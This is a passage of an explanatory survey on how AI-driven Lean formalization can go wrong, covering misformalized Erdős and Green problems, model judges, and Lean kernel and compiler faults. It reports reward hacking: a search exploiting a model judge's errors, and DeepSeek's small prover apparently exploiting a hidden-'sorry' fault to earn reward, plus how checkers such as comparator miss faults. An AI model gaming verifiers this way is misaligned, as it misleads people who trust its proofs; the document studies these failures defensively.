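None of these tests can confirm that a statement is faithful, so automated systems usually leave the final decision to a model. This brings judged fitness back into the search, which can exploit the judge's errors just as it can when a model grades whole papers. Ospanov and colleagues found clear evidence of this when they compared a model judge with human experts, first with one attempt per problem from each translator and then with up to 128.

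| Translator and attempts | Correct according to the model judge | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Herald, 1 attempt | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald, 128 attempts | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina, 1 attempt | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina, 128 attempts | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The judge was too strict with one attempt. When the number of attempts increased from one to 128, the judge's score rose by 48 points for Herald and 40 for Kimina, while the human scores rose by only 7 and 3. Most of the apparent improvement came from translations that satisfied the judge but not the human graders.

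Even a good judge may let through too many wrong translations. In *Beyond Compilation*, human reviewers confirmed about 96% of the translations that both model judges had accepted. Suppose the remaining 4% are wrong and, as in the earlier illustration, the search proves 50% of wrong statements and 2.5% of faithful ones. Nearly half of the proved statements would then be wrong.

Better translators also make a judge's rejections less informative. Let e be the share of translations that are unfaithful, f the chance that the judge rejects a faithful one, and g the chance that it accepts an unfaithful one. The share of rejections that are real errors is

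e(1 − g) / (e(1 − g) + (1 − e)f).

If f and g are both 10%, this is 79% when e is 30%, but only 8% when e is 1%. The results for the newest models fit this pattern. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their translations, but the reviewers found errors in only four. In one case it gave essentially identical translations 10 points and 2 points. Auditing benchmarks with a model has a similar problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Such alarms are useful for deciding what people should read first, but are not reliable enough to be the final decision.

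### Whether rewards lead to trivial statements

If a translator's reward depended only on whether its statements compile or can be proved, it could get the maximum reward by always writing `True`. None of these studies trained a translator on such a reward and tracked what it wrote, so how far it would drift toward trivial statements is unknown. There is good evidence of a weaker effect, that pressure to pass Lean's checks makes unfaithful statements more common.

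The best evidence comes from *Beyond Compilation*, in which GPT-5.2 received Lean's error messages while it worked, without further training. This raised the number of its translations that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number that the judges accepted from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but failed the judges' test rose from 9 to 76, or from 17% to 37% of those that compiled. One of the agent's errors made part of a theorem trivial. A condition was supposed to restrict every loop in a region, but the Lean version never used the loop, so the condition always held.

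Trained translators sometimes produce trivial statements. The reviewers found tautologies, conclusions of `True` and contradictory hypotheses among the errors of the seven systems that made a single attempt. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training to produce provable Lean code also causes silent correction. But they compared finished models that differ in size and training data, so they can't isolate the effect of the reward.

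According to Lin and colleagues, when a prover fills in the answer to a problem itself, reinforcement learning leads it to earn its reward by restating the question as the answer. They prevent this by letting their own prover propose new answers only if they are whole numbers or decimals. A reward for faithfulness should also help. When Mohammad and Sheikh used their consequence test to choose among a translator's attempts, unfaithful outputs fell by 47%.

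### From exercises to research claims

A translator's error rate can differ greatly between two kinds of exercise. Human experts judged 88% of Kimina's single-attempt translations of the original miniF2F test problems correct, and 82% of those in the benchmark's other half. *Beyond Compilation* found more than half of Kimina's compiled translations of university statements wrong, although its reviewers were models. Research claims differ from textbook exercises in several other ways, not all of which make errors more likely. For example, experts usually give an important theorem more attention than one exercise among hundreds.

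One difference is that exercises mostly use definitions that Mathlib already contains. Browning and colleagues rated the 207 papers in their sample from 1 to 5 by how hard the main theorem would be to state in Lean. Of the 50 theorems they formalized, 36 were at level 1 and none was among the 74 at levels 4 and 5. Their error rate of 22% therefore comes from theorems that are relatively easy to state. In areas such as symplectic geometry, a translator would often have to write long definitions first, and each could be wrong.

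Research papers also leave more unsaid, such as the assumption that a function is measurable. A "solution" of a differential equation may mean a smooth function or a weak solution, which need not have derivatives in the usual sense. Browning and colleagues sometimes had to ask the people who had proved a theorem what it meant. A translator working alone has to guess, and a new claim often has no known cases that could expose a bad guess.

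Finally, research claims are harder to prove, so a larger share of the statements that a search does prove are misformalized. Lin and colleagues saw this effect in contest problems. Their provers succeeded less often on AMC and AIME problems than on the easier MATH-500, and the two-answer test flagged a larger share of the statements for which Lean had accepted a proof.

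## Cases in which the proved statement was not the intended one

Even an accurate translation of a research claim can be wrong, because the published wording may differ from what its author meant. Paul Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine reports that Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each one for the Erdős problems website. In most of the following cases, the Lean code matched a reasonable reading of the text, but not the intended one.

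### Erdős problem 124

In 1996 Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of given bases, with each power used at most once. The bases are whole numbers d of at least 3 with no common factor, and the sum of 1/(d − 1) over all the bases must be at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Only powers from dᵏ upward may be used, for some fixed k of at least 1.

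Erdős repeated the question in two problem collections in 1997, but there the powers start at d⁰ = 1 and the condition on common factors is missing. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page of the *Formal Conjectures* repository, now states both versions. Apart from the condition on common factors, they differ in one argument of the conclusion:

```lean
n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0   -- 1997 version
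n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d k   -- 1996 version, k ≠ 0
```

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Harmonic's prover Aristotle on the problem, and it proved the 1997 version within hours. That version follows from Brown's criterion, a known result. By this criterion, if the powers are listed in order of size and each is at most 1 more than the sum of those before it, every positive whole number is a sum of powers from the list.

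To check this condition, take one base d and let dᵐ be its first power that is at least x. The smaller powers of d add up to

1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, as the criterion requires, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) sum to at least 1.

The argument fails for the 1996 version. With bases 3, 4 and 7 and k = 1, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no selection from it adds up to 5, 6 or 8. The same estimate now guarantees only that the powers below x add up to at least x − 4, which is 3 less than the argument needs. The hard part of the problem is showing that such gaps eventually stop.

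The distinction emerged quickly in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread that Nguyễn (2025) started on the Lean community's chat. Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement and check that the literature did not already contain a solution. Bloom replied within three hours that the proof correctly answered a question Erdős had asked, but that this was the easier of two questions and the proof appeared not to address the harder one. *Formal Conjectures* later split the problem in two. It credits Alexeev and Aristotle with solving the 1997 version and lists no solver for the other.

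The Lean statement faithfully translated the question published in 1997, so a perfect autoformalizer working from that text would have produced the same target. Bloom speculated that Erdős had the harder question in mind and miswrote it, but found it odd that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument. Perhaps all four mathematicians overlooked that argument, in which case the 1997 wording may be what Erdős meant.

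### Two problems about density

Problem 125 is the earlier question of whether S₃ + S₄ has positive density. Problem 741(i) concerns sets for which the sums of two members have positive density. The question is whether every such set can be split into two parts that each have the same property.

The word "density" has several meanings. The natural density of a set is the limit of the share of numbers up to N that belong to it. This limit may not exist. For example, whole numbers with an odd number of decimal digits make up about 9% of the numbers up to 99, 91% up to 999 and 9% up to 9,999, and their share keeps swinging between these values. The set has no natural density, but its lower density, the smallest value to which the share keeps returning, is 1/11, and its upper density, the largest such value, is 10/11. So the statement "this set has positive density" is false for natural density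 and true for the other two.

The first formal statements of problems 125 and 741(i) used natural density, and AlphaProof Nexus proved results about both. For problem 125, this reading makes a negative answer easier to prove, because it would be enough to show that the share of integers up to N in the set has no limit as N grows, even if that share always stayed above 10%. A proof that the lower density is zero also rules out a positive natural density, but the reverse does not hold. For problem 741(i), the choice of density changes both the assumption about A and the conclusion about its parts, so neither version directly implies the other.

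Tsoukalas and colleagues report that after these proofs, people amended the wording to "lower density" in problem 125 and "upper density" in problem 741(i). The agent then solved both amended versions, and those solutions are the ones on its list of nine. The original text was ambiguous, and the translator had chosen the most common meaning of "density". The amended problem 125 is still only one of the possible questions, because a set with lower density zero can have positive upper density.

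### Green's problem 57

Problem 57 on Ben Green's list of 100 open problems is to determine whether two spaces of functions on an abelian group are the same. An abelian group is a set with an addition in which order doesn't matter, and both spaces consist of functions with a certain quadratic structure.

Working without help, the agent first settled a formal statement in which the functions take real values. Green then explained in a private message that the question was meant for functions with complex values. The difference can easily change an answer. For example, the square of a real number is never negative, but the square of the complex number i is −1.

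The agent could not immediately solve the complex version. A numerical search in rounded arithmetic then suggested a counterexample, consisting of the group {0, 1, 2} under addition modulo 3 and a separating functional. A functional assigns a number to each function. If that number is at most some bound for every function in one space but exceeds the bound for a function in the other, the two spaces cannot be the same.

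Rounding errors could have produced a false separation, so the researchers wrote a new Lean statement that this counterexample disproves the complex version, and the agent proved it. Two of the researchers, Moritz Firsching and Bogdan Georgiev, are preparing a paper on the result.

The first proof was valid but answered a question Green had not meant to ask. Only Green could say for certain which version he intended, so a model judge comparing the text with the code could at most have flagged the choice of real values as doubtful. People also did more here than in the density cases, because they had to turn the numerical evidence into a new statement to prove in Lean.

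### The several targets of Erdős problem 728

Problem 728 is about how far a + b can exceed n if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. A reader quoted the website's wording in a Hacker News thread posted by cod1r. In that wording, C and ε are small positive constants, and the question is whether infinitely many a, b and n satisfy the divisibility condition with a and b at least εn and a + b greater than n + C log n.

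Taken literally, this is trivial. If a = b = n, both products equal n! n!, so one divides the other, and a + b exceeds n by n. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, suggests excluding such examples by requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n. Even then, the words "sufficiently small" leave a choice about C:

| Reading | What settles it |
|---|---|
| No upper limit on a and b | a = b = n |
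| a and b at most (1 − ε)n, some small C | An older result on a stronger condition |
| The same limits, any C | The proof by GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle |
| The largest possible excess | Not settled by this proof |

The older result comes from solutions to a problem that Erdős set in the journal *Elemente der Mathematik*. For a small enough constant C and almost all m, the product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divides (2m)!/(m! m!), where k is C log m rounded down. Multiplying both sides by m! m! shows that (m + k)! m! divides (2m)!. With n = 2m, a = m + k and b = m, this solves the second reading without the extra factor (a + b − n)!.

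Kevin Barreto ran GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle on the problem. The model's first answer dropped the extra factor. When the operator asked about arbitrarily large C, the model identified the omission and repaired its proof. The final Lean proof uses the same choice of a, b and n but makes k any multiple of log n. It shows, one prime at a time, that the binomial coefficient "m + k choose k" divides "2m choose m".

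By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides "2m choose m" equals the number of carries in adding m to itself in base p. For example, 5 is written 12 in base 3, and 12 + 12 = 101 takes two carries, so "10 choose 5", which is 252, is divisible by 3² but not 3³. A counting argument shows that some m gives many carries for all the small primes at once, while none of m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. If a power of a large prime p divides one of these numbers, that alone forces enough carries in base p.

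The opening theorem of Sothanaphan's write-up has the same wording problem. It states that, for any constants C₁ < C₂, infinitely many a, b and n satisfy the condition with a + b − n between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. It does not restrict the sizes of a and b, so a = n with any b in that range is again a trivial solution. As Sothanaphan points out, the proof gives much more, because its a and b are both close to n/2, but someone who read only the theorem would not know that the proof avoids the trivial solutions.

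The website's community had to reconstruct the intended question. Tao wrote on Mastodon that the AI had solved it more or less autonomously "in the spirit of the problem". He later added that the original wording had allowed unwanted trivial solutions, which partly explained why nobody had explicitly addressed the question before. Carl Pomerance has since shown that the methods of an earlier paper also solve it. Tao also observed that the new proof still works when the excess is as large as e^(c√log n) for some small c, which is far more than any constant multiple of log n. A faithful translator could not have chosen among these versions of the question from the website's text alone.

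### When Lean confirms the theorem but not the argument

Even when a formal statement is right, its proof can differ from the one people wanted to check. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. One is to produce any Lean proof of a given theorem, using a written argument as a guide, and the other is to translate the argument itself. In their example about a cubic polynomial, Lean verified the theorem even though the written proof contained a false factorization.

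A chatbot can also substitute a different proof when the original argument is correct. For a real symmetric matrix A, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written proof changes coordinates to make A diagonal, after which the sum is a sum of squares. When asked for this proof in Lean, the chatbot left out the change of coordinates and used the original entries. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), this gives a² + 2b² + c². Both proofs are valid, but Lean checked only the one that uses the original entries.

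This happens because the test for success requires only that Lean accept some proof of the theorem, and does not compare that proof with the written one. A model can never succeed by faithfully following a wrong argument, so it has to find another proof. A search that scored written arguments by whether a model could turn them into Lean would therefore give the false factorization a perfect score.

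Bastounis and colleagues found the same pattern in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI published the proof as a paper and as Lean code. One lemma in the paper solves an equation Nφ = F, where N is a combination of first derivatives on a two-dimensional torus. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of φ using m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5.

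The extra derivative comes from how the Lean proof bounds an infinite sum. The argument splits F into waves with frequencies k. Solving for φ can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, which uses up one derivative of F. The paper uses three more to get a sum of terms 1/(1 + |k|)³, which converges in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative. Its bound is therefore weaker, but the overall proof still works.

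The second example is an estimate of the effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between two flows, while the Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference changes in space. The paper cites a published theorem about certain operators, and the Lean code uses a more elementary bound instead.

These examples mean that readers who want to reuse a lemma from OpenAI's paper cannot assume that Lean has checked it in the form stated there. Translating the Lean proof back into ordinary language would not solve this problem, because someone would then have to check the translation. The examples neither show that the paper contains a mistake nor weaken the Lean proof of the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper's argument is correct.

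Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so a test of whether a formal proof follows the original argument has to come from outside the kernel. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for Euclid's *Elements*. Its main example is the theorem that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that one side is longer, cuts it down to the length of the other, and derives the contradiction that a smaller triangle equals a larger one. A much shorter Lean proof compares the triangle with its own mirror image and uses none of these steps.

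In Pistis, the system built by Mao and colleagues, a model first matches the sentences of the written proof to Lean steps, and human experts check the match. Pistis then proves the steps in order without changing their structure, and each step may use only what the text allows at that point. If it cannot prove a step, it tries to refute it. On the 92 propositions of the first three books, this exposed at least 52 gaps, including two references to the wrong proposition in the translated text. Mao and colleagues consider perfect faithfulness impossible, because a formal proof has to fill in steps that the written one omits. Because experts have to check the match, checking a proof this way still depends on judgement, as checking a statement does.

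### An easy proof as a warning

When Aristotle solved problem 124, Buzzard noted that the proof was short and said that most interesting problems probably have no very short solution. His remark fits the earlier calculation of how selection favours wrong statements. The trivial solutions to problem 728 are an even clearer case because they need no proof search.

The warning is only a reason to recheck the statement. In the same thread, James Hanson objected that no theorem of logic rules out short proofs of interesting results, even of Fermat's Last Theorem. Some easy problems are also still open because nobody has tried them. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* points out that Erdős's problems range from some of the hardest questions in mathematics to side notes that nobody seriously worked on. The proof for problem 138 was only a paragraph long, yet experts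 had confirmed that the question was correctly stated. A long proof doesn't guarantee that the statement is the intended one either, since it may establish a slightly easier version.

Reading the easy proof often shows what to repair in the statement. The proof for problem 124 relies on the powers equal to 1, which the 1996 version excludes. Joseph Myers, another participant in the thread, noted that people can often reformulate such a problem to rule out the easy argument but keep the idea. A search can therefore use the proof of an unintended statement as feedback, provided that someone reads the proof before the search counts it as a success.

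### Why the cases give no error rate

These cases became public because someone noticed the mismatch. Erdős's problems have a website, an active forum and mathematicians who know their history, and Green was available to explain problem 57. A conjecture from an obscure paper may have no such readers, so a proof of the wrong version could go unnoticed. But surprising failures also attract more discussion than routine successes, which makes failures seem more common than they are. These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either one is.

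The density cases at least come from a sweep with a known number of attempts. Two of the sweep's nine successes (22%) were first proved under a reading that people later changed, though with so few results the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 60%. This rate covers only statements that the agent proved. Among the other 344, a misreading that made the problem harder could easily have gone unnoticed.

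Myers suggested getting better numbers by running a prover on everything in *Formal Conjectures* at a fixed date, reporting every success, failure and misformalized statement found, and repeating this as provers improve. Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran such a sweep on the Erdős problems, but they mention only "several misformalizations" across all their projects. Even a complete count would include only the errors that a proof or disproof had exposed.

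## Cases in which Lean accepted a false proof

In the cases so far, the formal statement did have a valid proof, and the problem was what the statement meant. Occasionally Lean, or the software around it, accepts an invalid proof. The fault that allows this can usually be used to prove `False`, Lean's standard contradiction, from which any statement follows.

### The layers between a file and a verdict

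A Lean file passes through several programs. The front end reads the file, runs the tactics, builds the proof term and prints errors and warnings, including the warning about `sorry`. The kernel then checks the term, taking any axioms as given. If the kernel accepts the term, Lean records the theorem. In a search, another script converts Lean's output into a reward or score.

Lean's compiler, which turns definitions into machine code, normally plays no part in checking proofs. But the tactic `native_decide` checks a calculation by running compiled code and adds the result as an axiom, so the proof is only as reliable as the compiler. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that compiler bugs had led to proofs of `False` by mid-2026.

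### A hidden `sorry` in DeepSeek's proofs

The front end failed in a case that involved training. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover whose reinforcement learning relied mainly on whether Lean verified its proofs. The model wrote 32 candidate proofs of each theorem, and each earned 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. As in QED-Nano's training, each candidate was judged relative to the rest of its group. If 31 candidates fail and one is accepted because of a fault, that one scores far above the average of 1/32, and training pushes the model toward whatever it did.

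The paper's appendix contained two solutions to Putnam problems. Lean users examined them critically the day after the release, in a discussion archived as Zulip Chat Archive's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025). Wang Jingting noticed that both solutions used a tactic that searches the library for a suitable lemma, and that they proved almost nothing else. When this tactic finds no lemma, it fills the gap with `sorry`.

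Lean should print a warning when a proof is incomplete. In versions before 4.20.0, a certain kind of mismatch in the proof could suppress this warning and let the theorem bypass the kernel's usual check. A script that looked only for errors and warnings would then count the proof as complete. Because of this fault, a user who rechecked the model's miniF2F solutions under the old version reported no problems, and someone else later pointed out an incomplete proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* counts at least three affected proofs, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench.

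DeepSeek trained two versions of the prover, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The smaller one did better on some problems involving cardinal numbers, and *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that it may have learned to exploit the fault while the larger one did not. The evidence that training selected this trick is circumstantial but fairly strong, because the smaller model went through the same kind of reinforcement learning and a proof that used the trick would have earned the full reward.

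According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026), DeepSeek acknowledges in its technical report that the small model occasionally exploits the fault. Vamshi and Yang measured how often this happened on 659 Putnam problems by counting the proofs that compiled without a visible `sorry`, then removing those whose axiom list contained `sorryAx`.

| Method and attempts per problem | Solved before the axiom check | Solved after it |
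|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts, 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 25 |

With 128 attempts, false proofs made up 44% of the apparent solutions without tree search and 43% with it. Tree search found more proofs of both kinds, real and false, without clearly raising the share that were false. Two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, produced no false proofs in the same tests.

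### Fermat's Last Theorem and the compiler

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, with the editor's check marks beside it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces it to a disagreement between Lean's two ways of calculating. One follows a definition's logical meaning, and the other runs compiled code. They gave different results on an extreme input to a function that extracts part of a text. The ordinary calculation proved that the extracted part was empty, while `native_decide`, which runs the compiled code, proved that it was not. Both Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation follow from that contradiction.

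The fault affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms` listed an extra axiom from `native_decide`, so any search that allows only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement five days after the report.

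### The Collatz "disproof" and the kernel

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive integer N eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly replace it with N/2 when it is even and 3N + 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry`.

The false proof relied on an error in how Lean's kernel handled nested inductive types, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its members, as the natural numbers are built from zero and "add one". It is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition, as in a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler one before checking it. The conversion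 could drop some parameters before the kernel had checked them, and an invalid parameter among them was enough to derive `False`.

The error was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. The kernel omitted a check that the front end makes, so a proof written in the ordinary way could not have triggered the bug. Only metaprogramming, which is Lean code that builds other Lean code, could send an invalid definition directly to the kernel. De Moura mentions no existing theorem that depended on the bug. But a search is more exposed to such bugs than a human user if its model is allowed to write arbitrary code.

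On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the note for the repaired version, warns that the bug could bypass even comparator. The kernel bug repaired a week earlier, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol, was less serious. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), it could be exploited only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, which comparator prevents.

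The disproof also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel lacked, but an unrelated bug in nanoda let the disproof's invalid expression through. Bailey's project had fixed that bug a week before the report about the official kernel, but the disproof was checked with an older copy. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report on nanoda.

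Some people proposed restricting metaprogramming. De Moura considers this misguided because an attacker can also bypass the front end by writing Lean's stored files directly or modifying memory. The kernel therefore has to reject invalid definitions by itself.

### What each defence covers

Listing the axioms exposes `sorry`, invented axioms and reliance on the compiler. But a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean builds it, so the list is reliable only if the file isn't malicious. The list can also miss a theorem that Lean never recorded properly. In the 2025 discussion, Jason Rute argued that under the old version of Lean, the list would have shown no problem with DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof. In Vamshi and Yang's tests with a later version, 4.15.0, the list did expose the gaps.

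A tool called lean4checker runs stored theorems through the kernel again. Lean's reference manual recommends it for catching code that adds a theorem without having it checked. The tool assumes that the stored files are correctly formatted, but a determined attacker could corrupt them.

Comparator and SafeVerify add a comparison with a locked copy of the statement. Comparator also guards against the submission's own code. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, a page of Lean's package index, it builds the locked file and the submission in a sandbox, which restricts where their code can write. It then exports both to a simple format so that it never loads a stored file that might attack the checker. Finally, it compares the statements, checks the axioms and runs the kernels.

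The sandbox protects the locked copy as well as the computer. If someone has already built the submission outside the sandbox, its code may have changed the locked statement to an easier one. SafeVerify, the tool in AlphaProof Nexus, works directly on the stored files. According to Reservoir, SafeVerify does not check for commands that replace a definition with separately compiled code.

The three faults would have fared as follows:

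| Check | Hidden `sorry` | Fermat | Collatz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's messages | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Axiom list | Depends on the version | Caught | Missed |
| Comparator with the official kernel | Probably caught | Caught | Missed |
| Comparator with an up-to-date nanoda | Probably caught | Caught | Caught |

The "probably" is there because *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* lists the hidden `sorry` among the problems that comparator doesn't address. But according to its published description, comparator looks for the theorem among the exported ones and rejects `sorryAx`, so it should catch both a missing theorem and one with an incomplete proof.

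### How much a second kernel helps

A second kernel is useful only if it doesn't share the first one's errors. Lean4lean, a kernel by Mario Carneiro, also had the Collatz bug, because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel. Nanoda's errors were different from the official kernel's, but the disproof combined one from each. Independent kernels therefore protect better against accidents than against a search that can use both verdicts to find a proof that passes both.

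Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura's postmortem reported some two days later. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Selsam was deliberately looking for mistakes, so these cases do not show that a second kernel has kept a mathematician from accepting a false theorem. Lean's release notes describe a later false proof that nanoda also accepted.

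Paulson mainly objects that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle's developers construct inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code can't create a contradiction. This took years of tedious work, but it leaves less code to trust.

Lean's developers are also simplifying their kernel and have begun to prove kernels correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. A Lean proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is inconsistent. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz case, but the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still introduce errors. Breitner therefore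 used AI to make a Rust version, con-ron, and proved that it follows the same algorithm. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so con-leche is not a fully independent check on the official kernel.

Since October 2026, a single command has been able to recheck a project with the official kernel and four others. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But people are least likely to read the largest proofs, and de Moura acknowledges that external kernels can't yet handle the largest projects, such as Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem or another repository of more than 50 million lines.

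### Repairs to Lean and repairs to statements

A repair to Lean protects everyone who installs it, and people can recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel without reading them. But some projects keep using old versions. Vamshi and Yang's 2026 experiments used a version from before the repair of the hidden `sorry`, and DeepSeek's prover ran on a version that was about ten months old when the model came out. A search whose reward depends on an old version can keep exploiting a fault that Lean's developers have since fixed.

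Strong models will probably find more faults. By 1 August 2026, Selsam's hunt alone had led to six fixes. But a fault in the checker can usually be used to prove many statements, which makes it easier to notice than a bad translation. A search that suddenly solves far more problems deserves an audit, and its operators can also give it a few statements they know to be false. This test may miss a fault, since DeepSeek's model used its trick on only some problems.

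Misformalized statements have no such general repair, because correcting one doesn't correct any others. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) presents a deliberately misleading Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the sum to equal the target, it used a subtraction that stops at zero, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upward. With exact arithmetic, that pair was right for only one of 999,998 targets, the number 6. The proof passed all six kernel checks in Comparator's online version, and another kernel would have accepted it too, because it contains no invalid step.

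## Research results published with Lean code

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased model, and published Lean code with many of them. Mathematicians then had to decide how much "checked in Lean" meant for a result. Kevin Buzzard tries to answer that in a post on Xena, using the release as his main example.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

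Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. It counts 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

By Buzzard's count, around 45% of the papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code. Leech and colleagues count problems instead of papers and include only complete Lean proofs, which gives 42% of 372, or about 156. OpenAI promised to add more formalizations as it obtained them, so for at least some of the results Lean was used only after the model had finished.

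A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Buzzard also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, with no restriction on dimension or characteristic. Multiplicity is a whole number that measures how badly behaved a ring is at a point, and the conjecture is that it cannot fall when the ring is extended in a certain regular way. The Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement already, but the proof of the conjecture itself still depends on the written argument.

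Such code may express the corollary perfectly, so it isn't misformalized. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were complete. The risk is that people take the presence of code to mean that Lean has checked the main theorem. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, puts a "Lean" badge on each group of papers that has a formalization in the repository. A search that used this badge as its score would give the paper on Lech's conjecture full marks for a theorem that Lean has not checked.

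### Why the retractions prove little

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within 24 hours because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Buzzard attributes the retractions to a sign error and notes that none of the three papers had Lean code. OpenAI had warned in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

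All three errors were in papers without Lean code, but three errors are too few to show that papers with Lean code have fewer. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so if the errors had landed on papers at random, all three would have been in that group with probability 0.55³, or about 17%. If a single mistake affected all three papers, they count as one event, and the probability is 55%.

OpenAI also didn't choose at random which papers to formalize. Papers with short proofs and familiar definitions are easier to put into Lean and may also be less likely to contain errors. Formalization attempts could have exposed mistakes that OpenAI corrected before the release, in which case the papers with Lean code would have fewer errors than the model's first drafts did. A retraction depends on someone finding the error, and experts did not read all 722 papers equally closely in the first day.

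A controlled comparison would measure how many errors Lean removes in practice. It would take a set of finished papers, formalize a random half, and ask referees who don't know which half is which to look for errors in both. The case for Lean as a check on validity rests on what the kernel does, not on the retractions.

### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about a Lean repository, especially an AI-generated one, before calling its theorem correct. *The Footprint Moved*, an article on Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, quotes all four and applies them to the site's own Lean files.

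| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal statement? | Someone who knows the subject and can read Lean |
| Does the code compile? | Anyone with a powerful enough computer |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | A tool such as comparator, given a trusted copy of the statement |
| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? | Other kernels, if they don't have the same bug |

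The second question can be hard to answer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox in case it did something harmful, and his machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until he could see it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. Few mathematicians have access to such a machine, so most would have to trust someone else's report that the proof compiles.

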